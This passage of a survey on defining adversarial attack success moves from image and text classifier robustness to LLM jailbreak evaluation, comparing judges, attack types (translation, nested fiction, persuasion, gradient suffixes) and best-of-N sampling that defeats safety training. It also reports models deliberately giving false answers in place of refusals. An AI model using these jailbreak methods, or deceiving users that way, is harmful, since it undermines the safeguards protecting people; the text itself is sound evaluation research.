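Tramèr and colleagues trace this to the distance measure. Suppose the nearest image of another class is 0.3 away from a given digit, while a harmless change, such as adding a grey haze, moves the image 0.5 away. A model trained to give the same answer for changes up to 0.2 may still misclassify the hazy digit, while one trained for changes up to 0.5 will classify it correctly but give the image of the other class the original digit's label. Avoiding both errors would require a distance under which every image of the same class is closer than any image of a different class.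 They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label a new image by finding the closest match among one labelled example per class.

### Constancy and correctness within a ball

Training a model to hold its answer and training it to be right are different goals. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, state them as two requirements on the ball around x, meaning all inputs within a distance ρ of it. A model is robust at x in the constant-in-the-ball sense if it gives every input z in the ball the label c(x). It is robust in the exact-in-the-ball sense if it gives every z its own correct label, c(z). The corresponding risks are the probabilities that a randomly drawn x breaks the requirement:

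constant-in-the-ball risk = Pr(some z in the ball has h(z) ≠ c(x))

exact-in-the-ball risk = Pr(some z in the ball has h(z) ≠ c(z)).

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) notes that these are the corrupted-instance and error-region tests under other names, and describes the constant version as more widely used.

Gourdeau and colleagues use parity to show how badly constancy can fit a task. The correct label is 1 if a string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit changes the correct label, so a model that is always right must change its answer each time. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is therefore 100% for any ρ of at least 1, while its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), if the ball covers the whole input space, the best model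 under constancy gives every input the same label, while the best under exactness is a perfect copy of c.

The exact definition has its own difficulty, because the training data may not show which labels are correct for nearby inputs. Suppose the correct label is the first bit of the input, and in all natural data the second bit equals the first. A model that reads the second bit is right on every natural input, but an attacker can make it wrong by flipping that bit. More data of the same kind won't help, because nothing in it shows which bit matters. Gourdeau and colleagues use this example to show that any learning algorithm has an expected exact-in-the-ball risk of at least 50% for at least one of the two possible rules. Similarly, if every boat in a collection of photographs is on water, a model that detects water instead of boats would pass every ordinary test and then fail on a boat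 on a trailer.

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer exactness anyway, because they think an attacker's power should come from making the model's prediction differ from the truth. The choice matters most when many inputs lie close to the boundary between classes, and the 2022 paper on decision lists gives this as its reason for using exactness. If the classes are so far apart that no ball contains inputs from two of them, the two requirements are the same.

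One compromise is to let the size of the ball vary with the input x. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes that a model should keep its prediction the same around x only as far as the best possible predictor does. Under this definition, the best predictor doesn't have to trade accuracy for robustness. But nobody knows that predictor in advance, so researchers can't directly estimate the robustness score from data, and the paper proposes a substitute that they can compute.

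*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) changes the shape of the region instead. Its method measures how far an alteration moves an image towards training images of other classes, and treats movement in other directions as safer. In one example, noise, motion blur and stronger colours each change some pixel of a photograph of a rose hip by 240 brightness steps out of 255, but the photograph still shows a rose hip. A limit on the largest pixel change can't separate these alterations from an equally large one that replaces the fruit. The method can, at least roughly, because it uses the training labels to estimate where the true label changes.

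### Which of two neighbours is adversarial

Two inputs can be close together and have the same true label, yet the model may classify only one of them correctly. If the researcher starts from the correctly classified input, the other is an ordinary adversarial example. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, ask whether a researcher who starts from the misclassified input should call that input adversarial relative to its neighbour. Under their definition, neither input counts in that case, because the model must classify the original correctly. They acknowledge the ambiguity but maintain that the definition is "not flawed".

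The bank's model contains such a pair: it wrongly approves (1,1,0) and correctly refuses (0,1,0). Prediction change treats the two inputs symmetrically, since h(x′) ≠ h(x) stays true if x and x′ swap places. Whichever input the researcher starts from, the other counts as adversarial, even when the model classifies it correctly. Under the error-region test, only (1,1,0) counts, because the test considers only whether the model is wrong about the submitted input. Whether (1,1,0) is also an adversarial input in the broad sense depends on whether an attacker made it.

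The kind of failure a researcher reports also depends on the starting point. Jacobsen and colleagues note that a single altered input can be perturbation-based relative to one original and invariance-based relative to another. In the bank example, the model makes the same mistake on (1,1,0) whether the attacker starts from (0,1,0) or (1,1,1). The failure is perturbation-based if the attacker starts from (0,1,0), because the model's answer changes when it should not. It is invariance-based if the attacker starts from (1,1,1), because the answer stays the same when it should change.

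Mu and Lim's definition is therefore workable, but a count of adversarial examples under it needs to come with the model's ordinary accuracy, because a model that is wrong about every original has no adversarial examples. Defining adversarial examples by a change in prediction creates a similar problem. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a network that always gives the same wrong answer then counts as perfectly robust. Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that the model start out right. They require the true label to stay the same and the model to be wrong about the altered input, so if the model is already wrong about x, a change of zero counts as adversarial.

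### The cost of knowing the correct label

The error-region test is the most accurate of the three for an attack meant to cause a mistake. It gives a perfect model a perfect score, counts both over-sensitive and over-insensitive answers as failures, and doesn't use the original input to decide whether an answer is wrong. But it requires knowing c(x′), the correct label for the altered input. Wang and colleagues call it "typically not measurable" because researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs, so they use the corrupted-instance test instead. Prediction change is even easier to measure, since it needs no correct labels.

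Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a mistake and estimating the number of mistakes are separate questions. A researcher can use the corrupted-instance test to estimate the error-region score and check how good the estimate is. This seems right. Recent papers still differ on how much checking the estimate needs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) treats the three tests as nearly equivalent in its setting, while *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines a separate measure of robustness for each.

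The estimate can count successes that aren't really mistakes, and it can miss real mistakes. The first kind of error is much easier to check for, because people only need to look at the images that fooled the model. Bartoldson and colleagues did this with 2,629 images and a handful of raters. To check for the second kind, people would have to look at altered images on which the model kept its answer, and there are far too many of those to label. An attack program that searches for changed answers won't find these mistakes either. Tramèr and colleagues had to write a different program, which took minutes per image, and their most effective examples at the 0.4 limit were the ones that a person drew by hand.

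## When a changed text is a successful attack

A language model can change the wording of its reply without changing the answer. Asked for the capital of France in two different ways, a chatbot may reply "Paris" the first time and "It's Paris, on the Seine" the second. With ordinary sampling, its replies may differ like this even when the question is identical. The prediction-change test would count such a pair of replies as a successful attack. The corrupted-instance and error-region tests can't be used as they stand either, because most requests for text have many acceptable answers.

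Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, measure robustness by the largest change in output that an attacker can cause:

δ\*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), taken over every x′ in the admissible set.

For a classifier, the distance d between two outputs is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. For a language model, d would have to compare distributions of texts, and no standard distance between texts captures differences in meaning. People also disagree about which texts are harmful. Many answers fall between a refusal and real help, such as a reply that agrees to help and then gets everything wrong.

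### Meaning kept in the input and lost in the output

If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" in the input to a machine translation system, the translation ought to change too. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes that an attack should keep the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation.

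They express this with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, s, is the similarity between the original source sentence and the altered one. The second, d, is the damage to the translation. If t is the similarity between the model's original translation and a reference translation, and t′ is the similarity between its new translation and the same reference, then d = (t − t′)/t, or 0 if the translation got no worse. The attack succeeds if

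s + d > 1.

This is the same as d > 1 − s, so the translation must lose more than the source sentence did. It is a graded version of the corrupted-instance test, in which s measures how far the correct answer for the original sentence still applies.

Michel and colleagues attacked models that translate French, German and Czech into English, changing three words per sentence. They measured similarity by shared sequences of characters, which matched human ratings better than two other common scores. On one French model, an attack that could choose any replacement words caused average damage of 0.256 with a source similarity of 0.743, for a total of 0.999, just below the threshold of 1 for success. Swapping letters inside words caused slightly less damage, 0.236, but kept the source similarity at 0.866, so the total was 1.10. Of their three attacks, only swapping letters consistently succeeded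 on average.

Shared characters are a rough guide to meaning. In one example, the altered French sentence still mentioned July 1969, with letters swapped, and the translation lost the month, but the measured damage was zero. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would also reverse its meaning while leaving most of its characters in place. Another weakness, in the condition itself, is that an attack that leaves the source meaning untouched passes with any damage above zero. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting s and d separately, and using the sum only when a single number is needed.

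Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, divide instead of adding:

gain = (distance between the two outputs) / (distance between the two inputs).

The attacker may change the input by any amount, but a large change in the output is acceptable if the change in the input was also large. A high gain does not prove that the model made a mistake, so Henderson and colleagues compare it with the gain between pairs of ordinary inputs. For a model that summarises news, the average gain was about 135 for attacked pairs and 2.2 for ordinary pairs.

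The first of those averages is less informative than it looks. In one attacked pair, the two inputs were almost no measurable distance apart, and the gain was 4,694. That figure comes mostly from the small constant that Henderson and colleagues added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

Gain can also be high when the output is still acceptable. A model summarized a line about the leading scorers in the Bundesliga, Germany's football league, as "games standings". After a small change to the line, it wrote "Scorers after third-round period". The earlier work that supplied the attack counted this as a success because the two summaries share no words. Henderson and colleagues object that the model may still be right. But the gain for this pair is 9.5, more than four times the ordinary average, so it would also count as a likely mistake under their own comparison.

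Henderson and colleagues also describe an attack meant to make certain German words appear in a translation. The attacker changed an English sentence about a toddler cooking into one about a dog sitting. The model correctly translated the part about the dog, so the attacker got the chosen words without causing a mistake.

### Limits on rewording

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separate the attacker's goal from the limits on the change. A successful attack has to reach the goal, such as a wrong label, and satisfy every limit that applies. They describe four kinds of limit:

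- The altered text keeps the meaning of the original.
- It contains no new grammatical errors.
- It shares enough characters or words with the original.
- A reader would not suspect that anyone had altered it.

The limits on changing a text depend on the attacker. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs to keep its grammar good. Someone distributing an illegal copy of a document can make visible changes, because the people who download it don't mind them.

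An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. For example, if a classifier has to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Morris and colleagues tested two leading attacks of the time, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with synonyms until a classifier mislabels a review. Their developers had presented the changes as preserving meaning and grammar. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", people rated the statement that the meaning was preserved at 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. In one film review, "surprisingly romantic ride" became "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and "riveting" became "baffling". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, but a human reader might well judge the changed review negative too.

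An automatic checker found that 38% of the changes added grammatical errors overall, with 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. Two later papers make these figures harder to interpret. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people made the word substitutions themselves, and 34.7% of their texts also ended up with more errors, so some of the errors may come from replacing words one at a time, whoever does it. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), human readers found new errors in 40.6% of adversarial texts, while the same checker found errors in only 17.7%. Readers were also more likely to report errors in texts they believed were original than in those they thought a computer had altered, so being grammatical and looking unaltered are separate requirements.

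Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed that the changed texts kept their meaning, and added the grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on one collection of film reviews, and by 71 to 88 percentage points across five collections. Most of the drop came from requiring each new word to be closer in meaning to the old one. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two points.

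TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the advantage arose because TextFooler allowed worse substitutions. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

### Harm that doesn't depend on the input

These limits, like the limit on pixel changes, matter because whether a label is wrong depends on the input. Rando and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not apply to jailbreaks. If a model should never give instructions for building explosives, those instructions are unwanted whatever the prompt was. A complete rewrite of the prompt is then as much an attack as a small change, so limiting the size of the change no longer serves a purpose.

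*CCFC* (2025), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, defines a successful attack by the model's output alone. The attacker wraps a prohibited request in some context and tries to maximise the probability that V(output) = 1, where V is 1 if the output breaks the developer's policy and 0 otherwise.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines success differently. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into another prompt. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original request. The judge sees the response and the original request but not the transformed prompt, whose wording may hide what the attacker wants. The original request therefore defines the attacker's goal but doesn't limit what the attacker may submit.

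Rando and colleagues give the hard case of an attacker who pastes a harmful text into a prompt and asks the model to repeat it. They call this a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful new vulnerability, but V is 1 if the model repeats the text. Xu and colleagues' definition does not clearly exclude the case either. Suppose the model refuses a plain request for some instructions that the attacker already has. The attacker then transforms the request into "please repeat" followed by the instructions. If the model complies, its response contains exactly what the original request asked for.

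The case is trivial because the attacker learned nothing. A rule could therefore require the output to contain harmful information that was not in the prompt. This would work for harmful instructions, but not for every kind of harm. If a company's customer-service bot repeats a racist insult that a user typed, the company may reasonably call that a failure.

Requiring that the model would have refused the plain request separates the effect of the attack from what the model does anyway. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of copyright. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but certain models are not trained against this and will do it without any attack. A high score then reflects the developer's choice of rules rather than a weakness under attack.

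Under this requirement, a model that answers every harmful request has no jailbreaks, just as a classifier that mislabels every original image has no adversarial examples if the original must be classified correctly. A report that counts jailbreaks should therefore also give the share of plain requests that the model answers. "Normally" also needs a precise meaning, because a model that samples its output may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth.

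Some researchers think the missing bound makes the defender's task easier. An image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions. Each answer may then be harmless by itself, and a test that checks one output at a time would not detect the attack.

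The bound also made results comparable, because two image defences tested against changes of up to 8/255 faced the same attacker. Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could set similar artificial limits for language models, for example by allowing only a prefix of fixed length.

### From non-refusal to usable help

If the output alone decides success, the definition depends on which outputs count. Early tests looked for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer only if it contains explicit malicious content that meaningfully advances harmful behaviour, so merely agreeing to help is not enough. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

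*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) uses a still stricter definition. The answer must be relevant to the harmful request, be factually correct, give its steps in a workable order, and be complete enough to use. The table applies these rules to four kinds of answer.

| Rule for success | Agrees to help, then gives nothing | Restates the request | Detailed but false instructions | Correct, usable instructions |
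|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a disclaimer contains a listed phrase |
| Breaks the developer's policy | Depends on the policy | Usually no | Usually yes | Yes |
| Meaningfully advances harm | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Specific and convincing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct, ordered and complete | No | No | No | Yes |

The rules differ most on false instructions. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to give a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. Five judges, all running on the same language model, counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks, with StrongREJECT the highest. Wu and colleagues' own judge splits an answer into steps, checks each step with a web search, works out which steps depend on which, and gives a score from 0 to 1. It still counted 42.2% of the answers as successful.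 Some of those may have been correct, since the researchers relied on the models' choice to lie and did not check each answer.

They also tested the judges' sensitivity to order by rearranging the steps in 137 ordinary wikiHow guides so that at least one step came before another it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had passed in their original order, and the new judge changed its verdict on 61.0% of those it had passed.

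Wu and colleagues then ran their judge on samples of answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 from one benchmark, 17 of 49 from another, 15 of 68 from a third and none of 77 from the fourth. Nobody independently determined whether the judge or the original labels were right where they disagreed. On a separate set of 262 answers with human labels, the judge was about as accurate as StrongREJECT.

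The new judge is also looser than the definition behind it, because it can count an answer as a success even if the answer fails the fourth condition. Any score above 0.25 counts as a success, but a score of 0.50 means only "partially actionable". Wu and colleagues found that vague instructions could pass without the quantities or materials a person would need.

Correctness is the wrong requirement for some harms. Wu and colleagues note that a model should refuse certain tasks, such as producing sexual abuse material involving children or explaining how to make weapons of mass destruction. For these tasks, even a factually wrong answer is a failure. A threatening letter can also frighten its recipient without being factually correct. The strict rule, which requires a correct answer, helps estimate whether an attacker gained a working procedure, while a non-refusal rule shows whether the model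 followed its instructions to refuse, so a single percentage can't measure both.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small models with public weights (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests, which gave 150 combinations of request and model for each attack.

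The first judge counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, with helpfulness and harmlessness in mind. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed StrongREJECT's written instructions. It rated specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and its score was

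(1 − r) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A score above 0.5 counted as a success, so an answer rated 3 and 3 failed while one rated 4 and 3 passed.

The table shows the successes out of 150, added up from the rates for the three models.

| Type of attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a language with little training data | 144 | 94 | 4 |
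| Repeated refinement by another model | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Repeated rewriting by the attacked model | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| Nested fictional scenario | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Suffix found with gradients | 99 | 32 | 40 |
| Prompt found by genetic search | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Plain request, no attack | 19 | 2 | 12 |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 Vicuna answers to the translation attack, which a separate scoring model had selected. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, apparently because it treated translation as the task. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it gives the attacker only their own request. The classifier counted 40 of Vicuna's 50 answers as successes, so if it scored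 the same 50, at least 21 of those successes were only translations.

The judges do not keep the same order from lenient to strict across all attacks. The classifier passed none of the answers to fictional scenarios, while the third judge passed 56. The third judge also passed slightly more answers than the phrase list did for attacks that put examples in the prompt. A helpful answer can contain a listed phrase, for instance in a warning before the instructions, so a search for refusals misses some successes as well as counting some failures as successes.

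The bottom row gives the share of plain requests that succeeded without an attack. Under the third judge, all 12 of these successes came from Vicuna, where they made up 24% of requests. The suffix attack scored 34% on Vicuna under the same judge, only ten points more. Without the plain requests for comparison, a reader might credit the attack with the whole 34%.

The attacks in the table had different numbers of chances, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. The translation attack could use the best of four answers, while the fictional scenario got one. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of chances in a follow-up on Vicuna. At first, rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and the fictional scenario scored 32% with one answer. When rewriting got one search of up to five rounds and the fictional scenario got five answers, rewriting scored 16% and the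 fictional scenario 66%. This reversed their order, but the change affected both the number of answers and the number of starting points for rewriting, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In another trial, Nguyen and colleagues used no attack. They sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, the program they used to run the model. In the main test, with one answer per request, Llama 2 had no successes under any judge. With 100 answers, every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase. The classifier counted 80% of requests as successes and the third judge 50%. One author read the answers informally and estimated about 42%. Some answers that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

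Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. The informal reading supports this, but selecting from 100 answers also gives a judge 100 chances to make a mistake. Either way, the result is a problem for a definition that requires the model to refuse the plain request. The model refused all 50 requests when asked once, but it may have answered half of them at least once when asked 100 times. An attack that gets 100 answers should therefore be compared with 100 answers to the plain request.

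The study covers only three small models, the researchers ran the complete experiment only once, and nobody checked the third judge's accuracy on these answers. Qwen3-30B, one of the judges, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided the repeated-refinement attack. When it was the judge, persuasion ranked first, which might suggest bias, but repeated refinement ranked sixth. In a side experiment, smaller models rated the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Rephrasing an answer in a fearful tone lowered its rating by 0.44 to 1.95 points, although the rephrasing was meant to preserve the information.

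### Goals that need no judge

Schwinn and colleagues propose avoiding much of this difficulty by studying simpler goals. One option is to test for a single, easily recognised kind of output, such as slurs that the prompt explicitly asks for. Finding a slur is much easier than deciding whether a text is harmful. Another is to measure what the attack program directly optimises, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing. This allows a direct comparison of two search methods, though it doesn't show whether the rest of the answer would be harmful.

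Their most precise proposal is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input. The attacker succeeds if the model reveals the key. Researchers know in advance that a successful input exists, so if an attack fails, its search was too weak.

Image researchers had a similar check. An attacker who may replace the whole image should always be able to change the label, so if a defence appears to survive, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that this check did not carry over to chatbots, because even attacks without limits could not break models without considerable manual effort. The hidden key restores a version of the check, but testers still need a rule for partial successes, such as a key printed backwards or with one wrong character.

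Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that progress on a simple goal may not help against real attackers. Simple rewordings, such as putting a request in the past tense, got past most leading models of the time. People found this weakness after automatic attacks had missed it. Real services also combine a model with filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

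Rando and colleagues think a paper's purpose should determine how exactly it defines a successful attack. A researcher who wants to warn of a real danger can show that a model gives harmful help, and doesn't need an exact definition of "harmful" to do so. But showing that one attack or defence is better than another requires a goal that other people can measure in the same way.

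## Outputs drawn at random

Because a language model samples its output, a harmful answer to an altered request may have nothing to do with the alteration. A researcher testing an ordinary classifier can compare the labels it gives to the original and altered inputs, but for a model that samples, the researcher has to compare the probability of an unwanted output from each input.

### The expected score of an answer

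Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, define an attack on a generative model in these terms. From the admissible set, the attacker chooses the input x′ that maximises

E[R(y, x′)] = Σ R(y, x′) × P(y | x′), summed over all texts y.

P(y | x′) is the probability that the model responds to x′ with the text y, and R is a score for how well that text serves the attacker. The sum is the expected score, or the average over everything the model might write. The model's weights stay fixed, so the attacker can raise the average only by choosing a different x′. The admissible set may contain every possible prompt, or only prompts that add a suffix to the original.

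Suppose a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time (score 0), gives a vague answer 8% of the time (score 0.3) and gives a detailed harmful answer 2% of the time (score 1). The prompt's expected score is 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.044. If adding a suffix turns some of the refusals into detailed harmful answers, so that the model now gives such answers 10% of the time, the expected score rises to 0.124.

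The expected score becomes a probability if R is the judge's estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. The sum is then

Σ P(harmful | y, x′) × P(y | x′) = P(harmful | x′),

which is the chance that a single sampled answer is harmful. This holds only if the judge is well calibrated: of all the answers it scores at 0.7, 70% must really be harmful.

Geisler and colleagues chose the average because it is simple to work with, and note that other summaries of the distribution are possible. The choice matters when answers can be partly harmful. A prompt whose answers always score 0.3 out of 1 for harm has a higher average than one that gives a fully harmful answer a quarter of the time and a refusal otherwise. An attacker who can ask repeatedly would probably prefer the second prompt.

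Earlier automatic attacks usually maximised something easier to compute, the probability that the answer starts with a fixed phrase of agreement. Geisler and colleagues describe an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, that found a suffix that made the model start with the chosen phrase more than 60% of the time. In the answer they print, the model agrees to help and then continues harmlessly. One answer doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that an attack can nearly reach the older goal without getting any harmful content.

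### Classifiers that pick a label at random

Some image classifiers also draw their answers at random, usually because their designers added randomness as a defence. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomised classifier as a function from inputs to probability distributions over labels. The prediction is the whole distribution, and the label a user sees is one draw from it. An ordinary classifier is the special case where one label has probability 1.

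*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) adapts the prediction-change test by measuring how far the output distribution moves. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with probability 95% and "dog" with probability 5%, and an attacker's changes move these to 85% and 15%. This shift of ten percentage points counts as a successful attack if the threshold is five points, but not if it is twenty. Other ways of measuring the distance can give different results.

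Another approach is to average the errors. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), the defender picks one of several classifiers at random for each input, and the attacker maximises the expected error. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also uses an average. If the defender uses three networks with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an altered image fools only the last two, the attack succeeds half the time. This success rate is the same as Geisler and colleagues' expected score with R set to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one.

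### Repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one sampled answer is harmful. The probability that it is harmless is 1 − p. If K attempts are independent, the probability that all of them are harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, so the probability of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Independence between attempts is a reasonable assumption if each one starts a new conversation with the same model. The assumption fails if the provider blocks the account after a few attempts.

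Suppose a plain request succeeds 1% of the time and an altered version succeeds 5% of the time.

| Outputs sampled | Plain request | Altered request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The gap between the two requests is 4 percentage points with one output, 53 with fifty and less than one with 500. In every row, though, the alteration makes each output five times as likely to be harmful. The average number of attempts needed for a first success, 1/p, doesn't depend on K. It is 100 for the plain request and 20 for the altered one.

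An attack success rate usually covers many requests, or goals. The one-shot rate is the share of goals met when each gets a single sampled output. The any-of-K rate is the share for which at least one of K sampled outputs succeeds. Some papers call the any-of-K rate "Top-1", but others use that name for different measures.

Because p differs between requests, an evaluator has to apply the formula to each request before averaging. If two requests each succeed 10% of the time, the any-of-10 rate is 65%. If one succeeds 20% of the time and the other never does, the average one-shot rate is still 10%, but the average any-of-10 rate is only 45%.

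Real models show large differences of this kind. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 unaltered harmful requests to four small models, sampled up to 1,000 answers to each request, and judged the answers with StrongREJECT. Two of the models had extra protection. One used "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's output when it starts to produce harmful text, and the other was trained to return to refusing after starting to comply.

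| Model | Temperature | 1 output | 10 outputs | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 0.7 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1.0 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
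| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 0.7 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 1.0 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

If every request to Llama 3.1 8B had a 12% chance of success per output, ten outputs would include at least one success for 72% of requests. The measured figure is 31%, so the model answers some requests fairly often and others hardly ever.

Because of these differences, an attack can also be worse than another with one attempt but better with many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. One attack changes letters and capitalisation at random, and the other uses a model trained to write suffixes. The suffix attack succeeded more often with one attempt, but the random changes overtook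 it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%.

Sampling 1,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so researchers may want to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method, estimating p for each request from, say, 100 attempts and applying the formula, gives figures that are too low. A request with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts. The estimate of p would then be zero, and so would the predicted chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, although the true chance is above 99%.

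Feng and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the spread of p across requests. The curve implies that the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α comes from the fit. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In their tests, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the measured rate at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. The fitted curve may change if the set of requests, the attack, the model or the judge changes.

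### One output against 392

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of a probability, which a threat model has to define. Their threat model has three parts:

- A success criterion, which states exactly which outputs count as unwanted for a given request.
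- A distribution of goals, which describes the wider population of harmful requests that the test set should represent.
- Conditions, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources, information and method.

The researcher also has to state how the results for individual outputs combine into one result for each goal. Two studies with the same requests and judge can still estimate different probabilities if one samples a single output and the other samples hundreds. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such studies to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one.

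A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG uses gradients to find a suffix to add to the request. The other attack leaves the request alone and changes the sampling settings, such as temperature. The reported success rates were 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for changing the settings. But GCG got one output per request, while the other attack got eight outputs under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

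To test whether the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, and many that had almost never succeeded had a small chance of success.

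The any-of-K rate can rise while the average stays the same. In an extreme case, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, so the one-shot and any-of-49 rates are both 20%. If all 100 requests instead succeed 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Beyer and colleagues found a milder version of this with Llama 3.1 8B, where raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 left the one-shot rate at 12% but raised the any-of-1,000 rate from 61% to 71%. Temperature can affect the one-shot rate too, however. Chouldechova and colleagues found a clearer rise in that rate on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat.

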